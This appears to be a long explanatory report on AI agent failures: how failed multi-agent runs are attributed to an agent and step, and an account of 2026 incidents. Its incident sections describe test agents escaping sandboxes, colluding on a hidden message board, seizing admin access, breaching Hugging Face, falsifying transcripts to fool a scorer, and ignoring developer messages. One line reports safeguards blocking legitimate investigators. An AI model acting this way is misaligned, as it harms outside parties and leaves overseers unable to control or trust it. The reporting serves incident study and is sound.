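At OpenAI, staff from the safety and security bounty programs sort the reports and can pass them between the two. Other companies rely partly on HackerOne or a similar firm to sort theirs. There is little public evidence of how well any of these companies sorts reports. The forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* says that nobody outside OpenAI can see which safety reports it accepts or why.

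FLARE-AI could increase the number of reports organisations have to assess, because it lets one person send the same report to many of them. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that groups reports by meaning. The software would need to count the duplicates, since thirty similar complaints about a booking assistant are better evidence than one.

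Models could produce far more reports than people. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of the tasks without misbehaviour would raise about 5,000 false alarms, so even if it caught every real case, only about one alarm in 50 would be correct. If the agents reported themselves and gave a false alarm in 0.1% of the tasks without misbehaviour, they would raise about 100 false alarms, and a team could plausibly investigate them all.

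## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure, 2025 to 2026

An alarm can show that a run by several AI agents went wrong without showing where. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misrouted message can pass from agent to agent, causing further errors that obscure the original one. To find the original error, someone has to read the log and work backwards. Three experts took about 84 hours in total to do this for 184 failed runs, or 27 minutes a run.

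*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating the search for the agent and step that caused a failure. In the paper's test, which annotators labelled, a method receives the log of a failed run and must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success.

### The decisive step

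For a run τ, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t and replace it with a correct action. Keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps to follow correctly from the change. Call the new run τ(i,t). The mistake was decisive if the new run succeeds:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

A run can contain several decisive mistakes, so the definition picks the earliest:

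(i*, t*) = the pair with the smallest t for which Δ(i,t) = 1

Suppose the clinic's software firm rebuilds the booking assistant as three agents. An intake agent reads calls, a booking agent handles the calendar, and a coordinator directs both. The system should put urgent callers through to reception. This invented log records a failure.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Asks for a summary of a call |
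| 2 | Intake | Opens the transcript: "I've had chest pain since this morning" |
| 3 | Intake | Writes "Long-standing chest pain, wants an appointment" |
| 4 | Coordinator | Checks the summary against the transcript, as instructed, and approves it |
| 5 | Coordinator | Asks how urgent the case is |
| 6 | Intake | Answers "routine", because the pain is long-standing |
| 7 | Coordinator | Asks the booking agent for a routine slot |
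| 8 | Booking | Finds a free slot in a week |
| 9 | Booking | Books it, and the confirmation shows the caller's own words beside next week's date |
| 10 | Coordinator | Marks the call as resolved |

The problem becomes obvious at step 9, but the booking agent did what the coordinator asked. Correcting step 3, 4 or 6 would have sent the man to reception, so all three were decisive mistakes. The right answer is the earliest of them, "intake agent, step 3".

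A method could easily pick the right agent but the wrong step, naming the intake agent at step 6 because "routine" is the first plainly alarming word in the log. Picking the wrong step can lead to the wrong repair. If the firm tells the intake agent to rate all chest pain as urgent, the agent may still describe the next caller's sudden breathlessness as long-standing. A random guess is also more likely to find the agent (one in three here) than the step (one in ten).

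### The scores in 2025

Who&When, a test built by Zhang and colleagues, contains failed attempts at everyday research questions by 127 systems of agents. A program generated 126 of the systems, whose logs have at most 10 steps. The other is a hand-built team called Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps. The experts who labelled the failures marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until they agreed.

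Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge a log:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent that caused the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, and random guessing would have averaged about 11.6%. All three methods had close to zero accuracy on logs of more than 90 steps.

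An answer that is close to the right step can still help an engineer, and on the Magentic-One logs the all-at-once method came within five steps of it 43% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often across those logs, so a developer can use them to choose which agent to examine first, even if many of the individual answers are wrong.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these judgements went wrong. A team of agents had to find a figure in a university paper about feeding a dragon. At step 3 an agent searched the web with an inaccurate description, and at step 21 it searched badly again. The judging model identified a step in between as the cause, where an agent had tried to open a file and the log contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

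### Better readers and fuller logs

Newer models are much better at reading logs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent commercial models on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short logs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones. Claude Opus 5 was best at naming the agent, with 66.7% on short logs and 82.1% on long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, 39.3% is only 11 logs, and small gaps between models mean little.

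Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete logs. Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from its logs. In the clinic's log, nobody could tell that step 3 was wrong without the transcript from step 2.

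Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a test of 220 failed runs that includes each agent's inputs and a description of the system. Their best method for reading the logs identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and descriptions, step accuracy fell to 17%.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses the structure of a log to find where an error began. It maps which steps depend on which, then checks whether an earlier step accounts for each error. If none does, the error began at that step, which received good information and produced a bad result. In the clinic's case, the search would go back from the booking through the "routine" rating to the summary at step 3, and stop there because the transcript was correct. The method also discards mistakes that the agents later corrected.

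### Replaying the run

Ge and colleagues borrowed an idea from ordinary software testing, where code that runs in many failed tests and few successful ones is probably faulty. Their method, FAMAS, repeats the failed task 20 times. A language model turns the logs into lists of comparable actions, and a formula scores how suspicious each action is. The core of the formula is:

K = ½ × [f / (f + u) + f / (f + s)]

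Here f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, u is the number of failed runs without it, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. An action that appears in every failed run and no successful one scores 1.

Suppose the firm replays the clinic's call 20 times. Counting the original, 12 runs fail and 9 succeed.

| Action | In failed runs | In successful runs | K |
|---|---|---|---|
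| Opens the transcript | 12 of 12 | 9 of 9 | 0.79 |
| Calls the pain long-standing | 10 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 0.87 |
| Books a routine slot | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 |

The bad summary scores higher than the harmless act of opening the transcript, but the booking scores highest because it is how the system fails. This kind of statistical score measures how closely an action accompanies failure, so a symptom can score higher than its cause.

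The full score is:

S = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

The factor α increases if the action is repeated in the failed run. β is the action's share of all the agent's actions, and γ is the share of the agent's runs that include the action. When an action occurs more than once in a run, the method also gives that run less weight in f and s. These additions raised step accuracy on Who&When from 21.2% to 29.3%, and the full method identified the right agent in 57.6% of cases. They would not help in the clinic example, where the booking agent takes part only in failed runs and does little else in them.

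FAMAS took an average of 105 minutes per failure, almost four times as long as the human experts. It also needs a system that is safe to run again. A firm could replay a recorded call against a copy of the calendar, but should not let an agent send 20 more emails to real customers.

Changing a step tests the cause more directly than counting. Chen and colleagues had an AI agent read the log, propose likely steps, and rerun the system from those points to check what would have happened if the steps had been different. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain is small, perhaps because the rerun can help only if the agent has proposed the right step.

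### Testing hypotheses and reading internal signals

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of error before looking for the agent responsible. It turns each type of error on a list into a hypothesis, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A model then reads the whole log and decides whether the log supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or is inconclusive. The model names an agent only for supported hypotheses.

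This should help with failures that no single step reveals, such as the inconsistency between steps 2 and 6 of the clinic's log. On Who&When, it raised GPT-4.1's score for identifying error types from 7.0 to 13.1, on a scale where 100 means no misses and no false alarms. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at naming the agent, and its score fell from 55.6 to 43.3. Qiao and colleagues did not score how well the models identified the step.

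As a language model reads a log, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict from the activations at the end of each step whether that step was the decisive one. With a small open model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

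They conclude that models contain information about the failing step that does not appear in their answers. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the probe was trained on labelled logs. In a further experiment, the researchers identified the parts of the model that attended most to the failing step and used them to adjust the parts that determine its answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2%. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't usually have.

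ASCon, a model trained specifically for the task, has the highest score for finding the step that caused a failure (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026, *ASCon*). It combines each step's context with a profile of the agent that took it, and it found the right step in 63.3% of cases on a test called TracerTraj. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that an automated process produced the test's labels and question their reliability. Part of that process is inserting faults into runs, which makes the right answer easy to record, but inserted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

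| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short and long logs | Prompted GPT-4o, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short and long logs | Replays and scoring, 2025 | 57.6% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, short logs | Best prompted models, 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long logs | Best prompted models, 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full logs and reruns, 2026 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
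| TracerTraj | Specially trained model, 2026 | 81.0% | 63.3% |

Where the table reports several models or prompts, the figure for the agent may come from a different model or prompt than the figure for the step. The tests also differ too much to rank the methods.

### When several steps are good answers

All these scores rely on each failure having one right answer, which In and colleagues dispute. They gave 289 logs to three experts, who independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one.

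The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. In one example from the paper, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is fine with them writing code first. Someone reading the clinic's log might similarly blame step 1, believing the coordinator should never have relied on a summary to judge urgency.

In and colleagues therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and score a model on how closely its ranking matches that one. A perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier tests made models look worse than they are.

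That is probably part of the explanation. But their experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which makes disagreement more likely than asking for the single decisive step. Chen and colleagues asked for one step under a detailed rule, and their experts' initial agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. A shared rule seems to remove some of the disagreement. The low scores on long logs suggest that models still have difficulty with them.

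The answer also depends on how the decisive step is defined. Chen and colleagues hold that if a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, and still could, the decisive step is the one where it fails to. In the clinic's log, that is the coordinator's step 4, whereas under the earlier definition it is the intake agent's step 3. If different companies supplied those agents, the investigator would contact a different company depending on the definition used.

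A public experiment called AI Village shows how hard it can be to choose which agent and step to blame for a failure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that in 2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, the Sonnet agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. o3 made the first mistake, but the empty file made it much harder to correct.

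### From the agent to whoever authorised it

Naming an agent does not identify a person or company that can answer for it. In a framework written for the Australian government in August 2026, Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which means finding the agent or step that brought about the outcome, from principal attribution, which means finding who authorised the agent's action.

Suppose an investigator finds that the intake agent made the decisive mistake in the clinic's call. Reid and colleagues describe three reasons the investigator might still be unable to trace responsibility any further. All three agents might use the same login, so the calendar shows only that "the clinic" made the booking. The intake agent might serve several clinics without recording which one each task was for. Or the agent might have its own identity but no record linking it to a responsible owner.

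They consider both kinds of attribution manageable when one organisation controls every agent, because it can require complete logs and link each agent to a named owner. When the agents belong to different organisations, no organisation can impose those measures on the others. For example, the clinic could give the booking agent its own login, but could not make the intake agent's supplier keep that agent's inputs.

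*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a way to use a causal finding to grade each principal's responsibility. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then grades the remaining messages with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Each principal receives the highest grade of any message it was involved in. If two companies' agents each sent a command that was enough to cause the harm, each company gets 1/2. The system also marks a principal as a "conduit" if its agents only passed on what they received. The calculation can become impractical as the number of messages grows, so it covers only a slice of the incident.

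### Harm that no single step caused

Reid and colleagues give three reasons causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, or complete but hard to interpret. Better records and tools can help with both. The third reason is what they call diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no step is decisive.

Their travel-booking example, which they use to make a different point, comes close to this. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel for two nights. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary without the departure airport or class of travel, because the contractor never mentioned them. A booking agent fills the gaps by assuming that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct. The contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

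The booking agent and the chatbot each did something that normally works, though an investigator could fault the booking agent for not asking or the chatbot for not detecting what was missing. If neither action counts as a mistake, there is nothing to correct and the formal definition identifies no step, but a method that must always select a step will still select one.

Reid and colleagues suggest fixing the failure with a form that has a field for each detail, so that the booking agent stops when a field is empty. Whoever designed the handover between the agents chose its format before the run began, so a search confined to the log would miss that decision.

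Reid and colleagues say that in such cases an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents as a group. They recommend deciding in advance which person or role will answer for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one culprit afterwards. The method that Ryan and colleagues tested on the Uber crash could help decide who that should be.

### How accurate would the answer have to be?

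None of these studies sets a minimum accuracy for using a result to assign blame. That minimum should depend on the consequences of a wrong answer. An engineer deciding where to look first loses little if the answer is wrong, and a list of likely steps is useful even when the top one is right only a third of the time.

Claimants in civil cases in English-speaking countries generally have to show that a disputed fact is more likely than not to be true. A finding with less than a 50% chance of being correct could not establish that fact alone. On Who&When, the highest accuracy prompted models reach in identifying the step that caused a failure is just above 50% for short logs and well below 50% for long ones.

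The best scores for naming the agent are well above 50%. But if a contract required automatic fines for the supplier of whichever agent a model named, 82% accuracy would still mean that nearly one fine in five went to the wrong supplier. Criminal punishment requires much stronger proof, and none of these methods comes close to providing it.

An average score is also a poor guide to whether a method is right about a particular failure. The 2025 results showed that a method that does well on ten-step logs may be nearly useless on a log of a hundred steps. Anyone relying on a method's answer would need to know how often it is right on logs of similar length from similar systems.

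Agreement between two models about which step caused a failure is weaker evidence than it might seem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Suppose two models each find the decisive step in half of all cases, independently. Both will be right in 25% of cases and both wrong in 25%, and in 15% they will agree on the same wrong step. They would therefore agree in 40% of cases and be right in about 63% of those. This is only a rough guide, because the study did not concern failure logs and real models probably tend to succeed on the same cases too.

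Evidence from the failure itself would be more persuasive than a general score. The software firm could replay the clinic's call from step 3, 20 times with the original summary and 20 times with a correct one. If the man reached reception in 2 replays with the original summary and 18 with the correct one, that would be good evidence that the summary mattered, regardless of any model's analysis of the log. It would not show that step 3 was the only mistake, because correcting the coordinator's check might work just as well.

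In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises that humans keep control of decisions about causes. A person would in any case have to weigh the causal finding against what each company owed the patient and could have foreseen.

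## How alerts travelled in the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting around their limits since late May. Yet Hugging Face detected the intrusion, told law enforcement and warned the public before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own.

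The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computers with no direct internet access, and turned off several safeguards to see the models' full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

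### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file that nobody had supplied, so it left a note asking other agents for it. It put the note in Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosts to provide agents with software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that should have been working separately.

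By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, does not say whom the team told.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

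The day before, agents had also given themselves administrator access to Artifactory. Responders discovered this only after the agents' traffic overloaded the service late on 4 July and an alert the next day led them to an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

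### Hugging Face finds an intruder

On Saturday 11 July, agents obtained secret credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers and later ran their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests 13 July at the earliest. A language model that sorts the company's security signals helped flag the attack. Among other fixes, the company made sure that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which may mean the weekend slowed its response.

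Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. According to The Decoder, it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own role.

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. The agents had used credentials belonging to its own users, worked from short-lived sandboxes and passed their instructions through public services. Nothing in that traffic showed who had given them their task. Hugging Face also did not know which model the agents ran on, and thought it could be a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download. This is the failure of principal attribution that Reid and colleagues describe, made harder because the victim and the operator were different companies.

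Safeguards on commercial AI models made the attack harder for Hugging Face to investigate. The log of the attack held more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked requests to analyse it because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own computers.

### OpenAI recognises its own agents

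OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), whose timeline is drawn from a talk by OpenAI, gives the date as 16 July. The public warning had reached the company responsible for the attack within about a day, but OpenAI thought it might be a victim.

At 12.03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials on its network. The activity came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

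On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. When the investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two because the intruder in its systems had stolen them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found that name or whether an outsider could have recognised it.

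Hugging Face had a record of what the intruder did, and OpenAI had records of which agents did it and what task they were attempting. The companies could connect these records because the stolen credentials appeared in both.

OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility in its announcement on 21 July. A week later it added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

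### Why nobody stopped the tests

At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the first message board before the attack: the team that saw it in May and the responders on 27 June. According to the technical report, neither its existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they dealt with the outage. OpenAI has not explained why the information did not reach them.

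This may be partly because the agents were taking a hacking test. An agent that scans a network during such a test can look like it is doing its job, especially to someone who has to decide quickly whether to interrupt an expensive run.

The responders had an established way to handle the flaw they found in Artifactory, and they reported it to its maker within a day. They had no such procedure for the other problem they found, which was that agents were cooperating in secret. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories", and this behaviour did not. The responders closed the flaw and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The agents' tendency to cooperate in secret remained, just as the tendency behind the booking assistant's fault remained after a quick change to its prompt.

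In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that these matters were unclear on 27 June. OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have".

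Responders to the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had applied to the 19 July alert, the tests would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule would have applied only if someone had classed that alert, which was about odd credentials, as one of the most serious.

OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This comparison favours the current monitors, because OpenAI improved them using what it had learned from this incident.

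The agents could also have raised the alarm. One that came across the attack called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to join. A second recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but continued when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI describes agents that left the group or obstructed it, but none that alerted a person. It also does not mention giving the agents a reporting tool like the one Lee and colleagues tested.

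### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

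METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, correcting OpenAI's early explanation that they wanted the answers. Many could already produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would reject them unless they had been obtained in the intended way. In fact, OpenAI's version made no such check.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, to hide cheating from the scorer. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator with only the agents' transcripts would need to know which parts to trust.

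METR's researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The events in May and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their remit, so they did not test OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the omissions it points out. METR acknowledges that it tried not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

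### What OpenAI had not announced

Around the start of September, researchers called the Nightingale collective found that OpenAI's agents had been posting messages on an obscure German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites. The researchers thought these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web.

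OpenAI already knew about the wiki, and TechRadar accused it of hiding the case for weeks. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment (unintended model behaviour) it had already published. It added that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour when it did not look like a traditional security incident.

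*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six more cases that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In the earliest, from October 2025, and another from January, models uploaded material to public file-sharing sites without asking the user. Another model searched for other people's leaked access keys, failed to get the data it needed and invented a company's earnings. An unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 such notes.

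Any OpenAI employee may flag a case, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosing it. The company has set itself deadlines of six business days to publish a straightforward case and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally take longer, and an outsider may most need to act in these cases. However, OpenAI can warn an affected organisation privately before it publishes anything.

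OpenAI said its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but that it had found no evidence of a compromise. Transluce, an outside research group, reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government archive on 28 May and 9 June. The methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to them. It told the Canadian government about them on 28 September, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

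### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's admission of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases among its own models. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another organisation was running the tests and had left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

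Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up a fourth case.

Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic later disclosed two cases involving ordinary web forms. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the page's form to say it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. In the other case, a model submitted visa forms to a live government website when it should have stopped before the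 final step.

The false tip was an alert to an authority, and a spam filter limited the harm. But the police had no reason to suspect that the message came from a test at an AI company, so they could not have told Anthropic about the fault.

### How long the alerts took

The table gives each delay in days from the event. The delay is a range where a source gives only a month, and a maximum where a source shows only that the case was public by a certain date.

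| Case | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Publication | Days to notice | Days to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | Hugging Face, 13–16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 9 | 5 and 10 |
| Takeover of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | JFrog, 6 July | 5 August | 10 | 40 |
| OpenAI model's first upload to a public site | October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 16 September | Unknown | 320–350 |
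| Attempts on Canadian archive, origin uncertain | From 28 May | Not stated | 28 September | By 10 October | 123 | At most 135 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Not stated | July | Not stated | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | Not stated | Not stated | By 10 October | Unknown | At most 84 |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, so its nine-day delay is counted up to when OpenAI told it who was responsible. The delays look worse when measured from the warnings inside OpenAI. The breach came 46 days after the first internet access in May, 14 days after the alert of 27 June and six days after the alert of 5 July.

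OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it understood that its agents were involved, and told the public the next day. The long delay came before that, while the people who knew about the agents' behaviour and the people who could stop the tests had different information. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of its role would not have shortened that delay.

### What the authorities did

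The EU's reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models may not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, depending on which model was responsible. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the duty begins once a company has put a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the research model that led the attack.

Herbosch argues that the AI Act covered the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol makes this easier to argue because OpenAI was selling it, and agents running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test lacked the safeguards of the one it sells. If the reporting duty applied, the voluntary code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches would have given OpenAI until 25 July, since it learned of its models' role on 20 July.

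California's law does not clearly cover the breach, because nobody was hurt. The agents did try to deceive the scorer, but that would count only if OpenAI judged that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state keeps these reports confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that OpenAI did not file one.

OpenAI's technical report mentions no filing with either authority. The official action that became public came from US states. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 15 states told the company to preserve its documents, and that Alabama's sent it a subpoena in late August. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal messages, which might show what happened to the warning in May, but it comes after the harm, and the answers may stay private.

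### Poor security or badly behaved models?

Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented these incidents, and there is plenty of evidence for this. OpenAI let many agents share one set of credentials and gave them access to a service that was connected to the internet. Two days after finding that agents had taken over that service, OpenAI restarted the tests. Anthropic's first three cases began with a connection that someone forgot to close. On this view, a company that tests hacking tools should expect them to hack, and the remedy is better containment.

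The other reading focuses on what the models did when they had the opportunity. Agents in OpenAI's training runs also cheated on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, is quoted in Shepparton News comparing this to a pupil who cheats in every class, not only in computing. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their limits, and that this behaviour increased as training went on. Impossible tasks made it worse. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

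Experiments at both companies show that a model's behaviour can change while its containment stays the same. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several models that Anthropic sells. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during ExploitGym. This is evidence that behaviour matters, but also that OpenAI had left out an easy precaution.

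The two explanations for the Hugging Face breach are compatible. Better isolation would probably have prevented it, and so would agents that stopped when a task was impossible. OpenAI blames a combination of causes.

Poor containment is a weaker explanation for some of the other cases. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before it took a series of unauthorised actions in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 actions by that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents on the German wiki also had permission to use the web, and the model that sent the false murder tip was using ordinary web pages. A stronger sandbox would not have corrected the judgement of a model that needed the internet for its task.

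How OpenAI classified each incident also affected who heard about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first understood the breach mainly as a security issue. Security teams have long notified victims as a matter of practice, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within two days of making the connection. It classed the wiki posts as misalignment, for which it had no comparable procedure, and the public learned of them from outside researchers.

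## New federal practices, state rules and agent identification, autumn 2026

When OpenAI's responders found agents cooperating in secret on 27 June, the company had no established category for the problem. On 16 October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA proposed one in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, which the Trump administration now prefers to "AI". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which companies test models.

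### Control incidents and near misses

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Any of these may define the task or keep humans in charge, and they can be implicit. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one.

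The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, such as through a prompt injection or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model). The agencies explain that a control incident is identified by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative.

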